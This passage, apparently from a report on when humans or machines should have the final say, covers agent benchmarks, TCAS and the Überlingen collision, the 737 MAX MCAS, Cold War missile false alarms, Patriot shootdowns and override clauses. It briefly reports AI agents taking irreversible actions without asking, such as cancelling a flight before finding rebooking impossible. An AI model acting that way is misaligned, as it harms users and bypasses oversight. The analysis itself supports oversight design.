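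Language-model agents show a similar failure. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of simulated tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task, but a single different detail in the other means that the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. Some agents cancelled a flight, then found that they couldn't make the new booking, and only then reported the problem.

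The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. An agent that always acted or always refused would have scored zero. An agent's ability to hold back was largely unrelated to its ability to complete tasks, so making it more capable may not make it better at recognizing when to stop. The scores are not failure rates for irreversible actions by the latest systems, because about half the tasks asked only for information and the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

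### Whether the AI is willing to ask

The learning algorithms require the agent to ask, whereas the robot in the off-switch game asks because it shares the human's aims. An AI that gives too little weight to a possible loss could recognize the danger and still go ahead. In the running example, if the human blocks 5% of good actions and catches every harmful one, the AI has a reason to ask only if it counts the loss of 100 as at least 9.5. Below that, it expects to lose more from having good actions blocked than from causing the disaster.

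An agent that can ask for help won't necessarily use that option well. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of necessary information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Four models had three attempts at each task and could ask a simulated human for the missing information.

| | Database tasks | Programming tasks |
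|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved with all the information supplied | 86–91% | 67–85% |
| Tasks solved when the model had to ask | 5–39% | 1–9% |
| Share of information gaps the model resolved by asking | 14–61% | 24–36% |

Success rates were low partly because a single unresolved gap was enough to fail a task. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 rarely asked questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more on the database tasks, but its questions were often too broad to get an answer. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in those tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An agent therefore has to keep looking for gaps as it works, rather than asking all its questions at the start.

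Both instructions and training can improve this behaviour. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested 12 models in 144 high-stakes scenarios and found that explicit instructions on when to quit made agents substantially safer. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding relevant questions that filled gaps in its information. It became better at asking and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work. Neither approach guarantees that an agent will ask before a rare and irreversible mistake, so some operators use approval prompts that don't depend on the agent's judgement.

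## Human overrides in collision avoidance

Asking a human first helps only if the human has time to answer. Two airliners on a collision course may have half a minute left, so a computer in each cockpit chooses the escape manoeuvre. The pilots still fly the aircraft and can ignore the computer. In 2002, one crew did so, and the resulting collision killed 71 people.

### How TCAS works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works independently of air traffic control. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account of the 2002 accident, describes the process:

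1. The computer sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It works out each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes, and its direction from the antenna.
2. Every second, it recalculates how long the two aircraft have until they are closest to each other.
3. If they are on course to pass too close and that time falls below 48 seconds, it issues a traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic"). The crew looks for the other aircraft but does not manoeuvre.
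4. Below 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb".
5. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate their advisories, so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

(The times are for altitudes above 20,000 feet.)

TCAS assumes that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds and accelerates gently to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. In the remaining 30 seconds, this moves the aircraft about 700 feet. Each further second of discussion reduces that distance by 25 feet, so if the crew took 20 seconds to decide, the aircraft would move only about 340 feet.

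### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft, as well as a delayed Airbus on another screen and radio frequency, while his colleague rested. Because of maintenance, his screen no longer showed collision warnings and his main telephone system was off. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger about two minutes before the aircraft collided and tried 11 times to call him, but could not get through.

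The BFU reconstructed the last 50 seconds from the flight recorders, radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer:

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | |
| 43 | | | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | Advisory to climb, just as the pilot begins to descend | Advisory to descend | Finishes the instruction |
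| 34 | | Captain switches off the autopilot and starts to descend | |
| 33 | Copilot points out the advisory to climb; the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down | | |
| 29 | Crew acknowledges the controller and continues down | | Repeats the instruction |
| 22 | | Advisory to descend faster, which the captain follows | |
| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" | Does not hear the report |
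| 8 | Advisory to climb faster; descent continues | | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The controller had less information than the computers. His radar refreshed every 12 seconds and did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. He also could not see the TCAS advisories. He told the Tupolev crew that the Boeing was on their right, when it was on their left. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus.

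His instruction would probably have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. With the standard 700-foot manoeuvre, the vertical distance between the aircraft as they cross would be roughly as follows:

| | Tupolev climbs | Tupolev stays level | Tupolev descends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing descends | 1,400 feet | 700 feet | 0 |
| Boeing stays level | 700 feet | 0 | 700 feet |

Climbing would have kept the Tupolev clear in both cases. Descending led to the collision because the Boeing's crew had correctly followed their own advisory. The Tupolev's crew would have been safer doing nothing than doing the opposite of what TCAS advised.

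The version of TCAS on both aircraft could reverse its advisories only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. They descended almost together, so TCAS did not reverse its advisories.

The Tupolev's crew had seen the Boeing, but nobody can reliably judge another aircraft's altitude and path by eye on a dark night. The BFU accepts that pilots should in principle have the final say, but points out that they have no better basis for the decision than TCAS provides. In Garber and colleagues' model, the machine does not need to consult the human in such a case.

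The rules did not make clear to the crew whether to follow TCAS or the controller. The Tupolev's flight manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but described the controller's instructions and the crew's own lookout as the most important means of avoiding a collision. The crew had also never practised responding to TCAS in a simulator. The BFU assumes that they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend.

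### The near miss over Japan and the new rules

A similar conflict had occurred 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller in Tokyo confused two Japan Airlines flights and told a Boeing 747 to descend when he meant to tell a DC-10. TCAS advised the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. It was daylight, and the 747's crew saw the other aircraft in time to dive beneath it. The manoeuvre injured about 100 people on board, but nobody died.

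At the time of the Überlingen collision, international procedures still allowed captains to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. In October 2002, the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) require pilots to obey a resolution advisory even if a controller told them otherwise. ICAO revised its procedures in late 2003. According to OPSGROUP, an organisation for flight operators, pilots must now follow the advisory unless a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall, makes that unsafe.

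This rule effectively gives the decision to TCAS, although the pilots still carry it out. In 2004, the BFU also asked for a clear ban on manoeuvring in the direction opposite to TCAS's advice. If climbing would stall the aircraft, the pilot may have to stay level but should not descend, because the other crew is probably descending.

A pilot who suspects that the advisory is wrong also has to consider how likely the other crew is to obey theirs. Suppose the advisory has a probability e of causing a collision, in which case doing the opposite would be safe. If the advisory is right, doing the opposite causes a collision whenever the other crew complies, which has probability q. Doing the opposite is then safer only if e > q(1 − e), or

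e > q/(1 + q).

Manoeuvring against a TCAS advisory becomes more dangerous as other crews follow TCAS more reliably. If half of all crews comply, doing the opposite of an advisory is justified only if the pilot thinks it has more than a 33% chance of being wrong. If 90% comply, the threshold is 47%.

### How often pilots comply

Pilots do not always comply with TCAS advisories, even though compliance is compulsory. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022; first edition 2020), Michalski and Drozdowski of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, used radar recordings to check how pilots responded. The recordings covered 12 months and more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. They examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, but could not assess 144 of them because the required vertical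 speed was missing.

They used two methods. The strict one compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the published requirement at a fixed time after the advisory. The other allows for a five-second reaction time and a gentle change of speed, and counts a response as opposite only if the pilot changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction.

| Response | Strict, after 8 seconds | Strict, after 12 seconds | With reaction time, after 8 seconds | With reaction time, after 12 seconds |
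|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak or none | 24% | 17% | 40% | 34% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

*TCAS Needs Your Help!*, by the international federations of pilots and controllers (IFALPA and IFATCA), cites the 34% figure as the share of aircraft that manoeuvred in the opposite direction to their advisories. But most of these pilots were probably slow to respond rather than disobedient. About two thirds of the advisories were to level off, and the strict method counted an aircraft as going the opposite way if it was still climbing eight seconds later, even if its pilot had already begun to level off.

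Level-off advisories typically occur when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards an altitude 1,000 feet above or below another aircraft. The crew knows the aircraft is about to level off, but TCAS projects its current path and calculates a risk of collision. The pilot has information that the computer lacks, and a late response often does no harm. In a survey of 3,800 pilots, EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed* found that they did not follow 15% of advisories, most often because they could see the other aircraft.

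Advisories to climb or descend are a more serious test of pilot compliance. Of 38 aircraft that received one in level flight, as both aircraft at Überlingen did, only two were following it properly eight seconds later, even with the allowance for reaction time. In 24 cases the pilot had not responded at all.

Michalski and Drozdowski also measured the vertical distance between aircraft at their closest point. For climb and descend advisories in close encounters, the strict method gave an average of about 450 feet when the crew followed the advisory, 310 feet when it responded too weakly and 230 feet when it did the opposite. In one case, a crew that did not follow a climb advisory properly came within 24 feet vertically and less than a nautical mile horizontally of the other aircraft. These averages are rough estimates because they come from 38 encounters, only five of which had a correct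 response.

In 84% of the encounters, only one aircraft received an advisory, so most wrong responses could not have repeated Überlingen. In the other 172, each crew's safety depended partly on whether the other crew complied. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports that an average of about 50 aircraft a day flew with resolution advisories switched off, so their crews had none to follow.

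### Letting the computer fly the manoeuvre

One remedy is to let the autopilot carry out the advisory. The Airbus A380 and A350 can do this without pilot action, according to 50 Sky Shades. Airbus adopted the technology partly because it feared pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly.

But automation does not improve every response. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that pilots complied fully in 68% of test runs. Automatic execution raised this share but greatly reduced the time spent in compliance during crossing climbs, when an aircraft has to climb through the other's altitude. A training programme also improved compliance. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that only about 30% of training covers crossing advisories, so pilots get little practice at them.

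The case for letting a system act without the pilot's consent is stronger in fighter aircraft, because the pilot may be unconscious. The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on its F-16s in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up.

In May 2016, a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and his F-16 dived towards the ground. His instructor radioed him to pull up, but the collision avoidance system recovered the aircraft before the student could. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer credited the system with saving at least ten pilots.

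The system acts by default and a conscious pilot can override it, which reverses the usual approval process. Its designers put avoiding harm and not interfering with the pilot ahead of preventing every crash. It therefore waits until almost the last moment, when a pilot who was aware of the danger would normally have pulled up already. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and they might switch off a system that interrupted them too often.

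### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automated function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) caused the emergency. It pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so if that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

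On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, an automated system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the motor MCAS used. The pilots of flight 610 had the same override, but Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

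After the crash, Boeing told pilots how to use the switches. In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them to turn off the motor MCAS used to move the nose, but they still could not control the aircraft because it was flying too fast for them to correct the nose position by hand. They turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagree. It now acts only once each time the sensors show too steep an angle, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. These changes make MCAS more likely to do nothing when it should act, which is acceptable because an aircraft in normal flight does not need it.

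### When the machine should have the last word

A shortage of time is a reason to follow the machine only if the machine is usually right. MCAS also left pilots little time, but they needed it to correct the system's mistakes. A pilot who responds to a TCAS advisory by consulting a controller uses up the time needed for the manoeuvre and may learn nothing useful, so waiting has little quasi-option value.

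The case for letting the machine act is also stronger when doing nothing is dangerous. Two aircraft on a collision course will hit each other if neither crew acts, and an unconscious pilot's aircraft will hit the ground. On both fatal MCAS flights, it would have been safe for the system to do nothing. Missile-warning officers may likewise avoid an irreversible mistake by holding back, so their overrides need to be considered separately.

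The need for coordination is another reason for pilots to follow TCAS, even if their judgement is as good as the computer's. Each TCAS computer chooses a manoeuvre on the assumption that the other aircraft will do the opposite. A pilot who overrides it changes what is safe for the other crew, who may not find out in time. The F-16 system does not depend on another aircraft in this way, so it can give the pilot more freedom to override it.

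An automated system's task has to be narrow enough to test, including with faulty inputs. TCAS is limited to vertical manoeuvres, and engineers can simulate large numbers of encounters before crews depend on it. MCAS also had a narrow task, but it relied on one sensor, so a single ordinary fault was dangerous. Even a well-tested system needs an override for situations it can't detect, and that override has to work at the speeds reached in an emergency and in the time available.

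An AI agent about to delete an archive usually meets none of these conditions, because a short delay does little harm, leaving the archive alone is safe, and no other agent is relying on the deletion. An AI that controls an emergency gas valve may meet several of them.

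## Human overrides in missile early warning

Several times during the Cold War, computers reported missile attacks that were not happening. Officers judged the reports false, and no missiles were launched. People often cite these cases as proof that humans should keep the decision on irreversible actions, such as a nuclear launch. The cases support human control largely because the officers could check each alarm against evidence that had not passed through the faulty machine.

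### From sensor to decision

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the American system worked at the time. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch. Ground radars then tracked the missile, within minutes if a submarine had fired it and several minutes later if it came from Soviet territory. Because heat and radar echoes are different physical signals, something that caused a false alarm in one kind of sensor was unlikely to cause one in the other.

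Computers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado, analyzed the data. They sent the results to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, and to the Pentagon's command centre and its backup. The satellites and one type of radar also sent data on submarine-launched missiles straight to all four command posts, so officers could compare NORAD's analysis with the original data.

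Officers assessed anything suspicious in up to three conferences:

| Conference | Who took part | Number from January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 routine, 147 on possible threats |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers as well | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the President | 0 |

No machine in this chain could launch a weapon, so an officer who dismissed an alarm was rejecting advice. The pilots who fought the 737 MAX's automated system, by contrast, were trying to stop something it was already doing.

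### Why an alarm is usually false

Suppose each day there is a 1-in-a-million chance of an attack and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, and the system detects 99% of attacks. Over a million days, it would produce about 0.99 real alarms and 1,000 false ones. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore 0.99/1,000.99, or about 0.1%. An attack is nearly 1,000 times as likely given an alarm as it was before, but the alarm is still almost certainly false.

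A second sensor can change this. Suppose it would confirm 99% of real attacks but only 0.1% of false alarms:

| Daily chance of attack | Chance the alarm is real | If the second sensor confirms it | If the second sensor shows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 49% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 1% |

These figures are all invented, but they show how much the result depends on the second sensor being independent. If both readings come through the same broken computer, the second adds no information and the chance stays at 0.1%. The lower rows could describe an international crisis, when alarms are more believable and false ones are harder to dismiss.

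Engineers can't eliminate false alarms just by making the sensors less sensitive, because the system would then miss some real launches. Hart and Goldwater call balancing these two risks a continuing problem, since other sources in the atmosphere and on the ground give off heat like a missile's. Even real launches are rarely attacks. *The Big Hole in NORAD*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the American warning centre received data on up to 600 real launches a year.

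### NORAD's false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 3 October 1979, a radar on the west coast picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it with "high confidence" as a submarine-launched missile that would land about 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, William Odom (1979), a military aide in the White House, described the conference call that followed. He found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat its confidence while he wondered how to use the last four or five minutes. The duty officer at the Pentagon considered bringing in the defense secretary but decided against it because a second radar had not confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

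Five weeks later, on 9 November, data from a simulated attack entered NORAD's live warning display and appeared at the other command posts. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the displays showed the pattern of an all-out attack, so the officers could not reject it as implausible. In an explanation for President Carter that Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, while the satellites and radars were working normally and showed none. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the inconsistencies within a minute, and the threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

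By then the system had already triggered some precautions. Ten fighters had taken off, as had the plane from which the President would command a nuclear war, though the President was not aboard. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, but the data came from software that NORAD was testing. NORAD's commander also later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but was turned down for lack of funds.

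On 15 March 1980, Soviet submarines set off an alarm by firing four missiles in a training exercise. The possible paths of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had correctly detected the launch, but officers had to wait to learn where the missiles were going. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once officers knew that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

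On 3 June 1980, at about 2:26 a.m., SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any. Bomber crews started their engines anyway. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and then the Pentagon's display showed submarine missiles. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong:

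- The sensors had detected nothing.
- The numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack.
- The command posts were seeing different things.

Investigators traced the error to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD had no display showing what it was sending, so its officers could not see the error. The fault recurred three days later while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. This time officers handled it without a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), although some bomber crews again started their engines. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests.

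### How close these alarms came to a launch

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war. Starting a bomber's engines is reversible, and sending it to attack would have required several more decisions by senior leaders. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, says that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 GAO testified that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the senators were assessing the risk of a nuclear attack and GAO was also concerned with the crises and premature reactions that could come before one.

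Some facts are still disputed. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert in November 1979, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. Brown had an interest in reassuring the President, but he was reporting within weeks of the event and had access to the records.

The most alarming story comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who had worked for the National Security Council. Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to say that about 250 missiles were coming, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back. He was a minute away from calling the President when Odom rang a third time to say other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates the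 calls to 9 November 1979, while Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. The story was published years later and at second hand, so some details may be wrong. If it is accurate, the alarm came much closer to reaching the President than reporters learned at the time.

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argued that officials took too much comfort from these outcomes. The same errors might have had worse consequences during Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American precautions could have looked threatening on Soviet screens. When reporters asked about this, a US defense official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

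### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge at the bunker that monitored Soviet warning satellites. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) describes how the system reported one American missile and then four more. Petrov had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and neither radar nor telescope had confirmed these five. He told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he was not sure. Investigators later found that sunlight reflecting off cloud tops had triggered the alarm, according to *A posthumous honor for the man who saved the world* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2018).

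Petrov's judgement was correct, but historians disagree about whether it prevented a war. On the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), the analyst Pavel Podvig argues that it probably did not. The computer sent its alarm up the chain automatically, and at least three more command centres had to assess it, ending with the General Staff. Podvig is certain that someone would have recognized it as false. Even if nobody had, the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command that made retaliation possible, because the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning alone. No missile would have left its silo until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory.

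Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought that Soviet leaders with a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated if their officers had reported an attack. Podvig's account of Soviet plans is more persuasive because he explains the procedure in detail. However, frightened leaders might not have followed those plans, and Podvig himself says that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

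### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing the three people aboard the two planes. Patriot is a ground-based system that uses radar to find incoming missiles and fires interceptors at them. Its crews could refuse to fire, but they had little time to decide and usually trusted the computer.

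The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This design suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft made 41,000 flights. If the computer had mistaken one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have given 41 false missile warnings and nine correct ones.

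A system of coded radio signals meant to identify friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Crews had few other sources of information. The Board describes a battery on the battlefield as "very much alone", with weak links to other radars and sometimes to its own headquarters. Operators saw the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills operators needed to keep track of aircraft.

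The crew that shot down the Tornado believed it was a missile homing in on their radar. British investigators concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft. Someone had also approved the launch that killed the Navy pilot, according to a summary published with The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004). Human decisions did not prevent either shootdown because the people making them relied on the computer's mistaken classification.

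Theodore Postol, a physicist and critic of the system, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, that with Iraq's air force grounded there was never a reason to fire at an aircraft. The crews could have known without any sensor that Iraq's air force was grounded. Knowing this would not have helped a crew that had already accepted that its target was a missile, but it was a good reason to doubt the classification. The Board recommended giving operators more control, along with new software, displays and training. It also judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since the crews had stopped at least eight of the nine missiles and none caused any damage. Crews that did more checking would still have to stop missiles as reliably.

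### Did human judgement prevent disaster?

The officers who handled the missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983 correctly judged them to be false alarms, but this is weaker evidence of human reliability than it seems. If an officer had believed a false alarm and started a nuclear war, there might be no historians left to record it. Anyone looking back from a world without such a war will therefore find a reassuring record, whether the officers were reliable or lucky.

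There are also few cases. At the 95% confidence level, four correct judgements in four threat assessment conferences are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%. Counting all 147 display conferences on possible threats lowers the upper limit to about 2%. But many of those were probably easy to resolve, and with roughly 100 such conferences a year, a 2% failure rate would still mean about two errors a year.

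Another gap is that none of the alarms was real, so an officer who dismissed every one without looking would have had the same perfect record. If the proposed action is responding to an alarm, the record gives some evidence about the human catch rate but none about the false-block rate, here the share of real attacks that people would dismiss. Hart and Goldwater worried about this, and asked whether controllers so good at recognizing bad data could have dealt with a real attack that began with bad data. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, was disturbed by the opposite danger, a "complacency" about false alerts, which he thought were fairly common.

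The officers' judgement is also hard to separate from the equipment that informed it. A rule to do nothing drastic until a second sensor agreed would have rejected the October, November and June alarms in the United States, and Petrov's alarm as well. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff adopted much the same rule in June 1980. According to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive, they ordered that forces not raise their readiness in response to computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat. A computer could apply that rule, but people were more useful where nobody had written a rule in advance, as when SAC's officers noticed that the numbers on their screens were changing at random, or when Petrov wondered why anyone would start a war with five missiles.

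Overriding false alarms also did not fix the systems that produced them. GAO found in 1985 that false events had continued after NORAD's corrections. Each one gave officers another chance to make a mistake, so fewer false alarms would have lowered the risk of a wrong decision even if officers' judgement had stayed the same.

### When waiting is survivable

Unlike pilots who receive a TCAS advisory, a government that receives a missile alarm can often wait and still respond. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, W the harm from starting a war by mistake, and M the extra harm from failing to respond in time to a real attack. Launching at once is better only if

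pM > (1 − p)W.

If the alarm has a 0.1% chance of being real, M would have to be about 1,000 times as large as W to justify acting on it. Once a second sensor has raised the chance to 49%, M needs to be only slightly larger than W. The case for holding back is therefore extremely strong at the first alarm, but once independent evidence supports the warning, it depends much more on the consequences of delay.

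Governments can make delay less harmful by ensuring that some missiles and submarines would survive an attack, so that leaders could retaliate afterwards, as the Soviet Union planned to. Waiting then has a large quasi-option value, because evidence arrives within minutes, as other sensors either detect the missiles or don't and the predicted time of impact passes. In the meantime, crews can board their aircraft and start the engines, which keeps forces safe without committing anyone to an attack, although an adversary may misread these steps.

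Delay looks more dangerous when missiles come from submarines, because they can arrive sooner than the roughly 30 minutes a land-based missile takes and can destroy command posts. Brzezinski believed that the President would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Blair argued that American safeguards had weakened in the late 1970s, when war plans began to include launching missiles while an attack was still under way. Planning to launch before the enemy's missiles land leaves leaders little time to discover that a warning is false.

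A Patriot crew has less time to wait because a real missile may be seconds from impact. But waiting a little longer before firing at the Tornado would probably have saved two lives. How long a human should wait depends on when the next independent evidence will arrive and whether the people at risk can survive until then.

### Commitments on human control

Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons as AI improves. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

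In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia voted against it. Neither the resolution nor the Lima statement is legally binding or provides for inspections. Inspections would be difficult because a government would have to reveal how its most secret systems work.

The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it does not exclude AI from interpreting the sensors, judging whether an alarm is real or recommending a response. The American commitment also covers actions critical to informing the President, although officials still have to decide which actions are critical.

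A human can also be formally responsible for a decision but have little left to decide. Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s, allowed a few officers in a deep bunker to send launch orders to missiles across the country if nuclear weapons had exploded and contact with the leadership had failed. This kept humans in the launch process, but the officers would have had almost no way to check what had happened outside the bunker.

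An AI that combined every satellite and radar signal into one assessment might be more accurate than NORAD's system was in 1979. But officers recognized the 1979 alarm as false by comparing NORAD's display with data that came directly from the sensors, and a president who saw only the AI's conclusion could not make that comparison.

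## Clauses that move authority in extreme situations

An operator can let one party decide in ordinary conditions and have another take over when a stated trigger occurs, an arrangement called state-contingent authority. An escape clause that hands control to a human in extreme situations guards against an AI whose judgement nobody has tested there. Control can also pass to a machine in case the human is too slow or too attached to the plan, as when pilots with 35 seconds left must follow TCAS. Deimen and Szalay's result on extreme states supports handing control to the machine, but only if the AI stays reliable in those states.

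### An override at a fixed cost

In 1992, the economist Susanne Lohmann analyzed a clause that returns control to the principal, using central banks as the example. A government that sets monetary policy itself is tempted to create more inflation than people expect, because this briefly raises employment. People learn to expect the inflation and raise wages in advance, so employment no longer rises. The government can appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but that banker will respond too weakly to a large economic shock. In Lohmann's model, the government therefore keeps the right to override the banker but takes a fixed loss if it does so.

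A small version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let π be inflation, πᵉ the inflation people expect, and u a shock that both the government and the banker see. Employment differs from its normal level by π − πᵉ − u, and the government would like the difference to be 1. Its loss is

(π − πᵉ − u − 1)² + π².

The shock is zero 98% of the time, and +10 or −10 with a 1% chance each. An override costs 0.5.

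| Who sets inflation | Expected loss with no override | Expected loss with the override clause |
|---|---|---|
| The government | 3.00 | – |
| A banker who gives inflation 3 times the government's weight | 2.36 | 2.13 |
| A banker who gives inflation 9 times the government's weight | 2.65 | 2.03 |

Even a government that could commit perfectly to the best rule would lose 2.00. The clause makes the stricter banker the better choice of the two. Without it, the stricter banker is worse because a weak response to a large shock is so harmful.

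In ordinary conditions, the banker acts freely because the disagreement with the government is too small to justify an override. After a shock of +10, the less strict banker prefers inflation of 2.8 and the government prefers 5.7. The banker chooses 5.2, which is just close enough to 5.7 that the government does not accept the loss of 0.5 from intervening. The government never uses the override, so the absence of interventions does not show that the clause has no effect.

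Overriding has to be neither too easy nor too hard. If it took no effort, the government would intervene every day and bring back the original problem, but if it were extremely difficult, the banker could ignore the threat. Overriding an AI system might require a second manager's signature or a written justification. This would discourage the small corrections that undermine delegation but still let the human intervene when the disagreement is large.

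In Lohmann's model, the government sees the shock as clearly as the banker does. A dam operator who can't see the state of the world would not know when to override the AI, and the AI would have little reason to adjust its decision. The operator also has to override the action before it takes effect.

### Asking to go beyond a cap

Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study a principal who can't see the state but can pay to verify it. The agent chooses freely up to a threshold. To go further, it must ask for an audit, and if the audit shows a sufficiently extreme state, it gets the action the principal considers right. Many companies set budgets this way, requiring a division manager who needs more than the limit to send headquarters the project's documents. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, describe a similar arrangement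 in which a government must verify its circumstances before exceeding its tariff cap.

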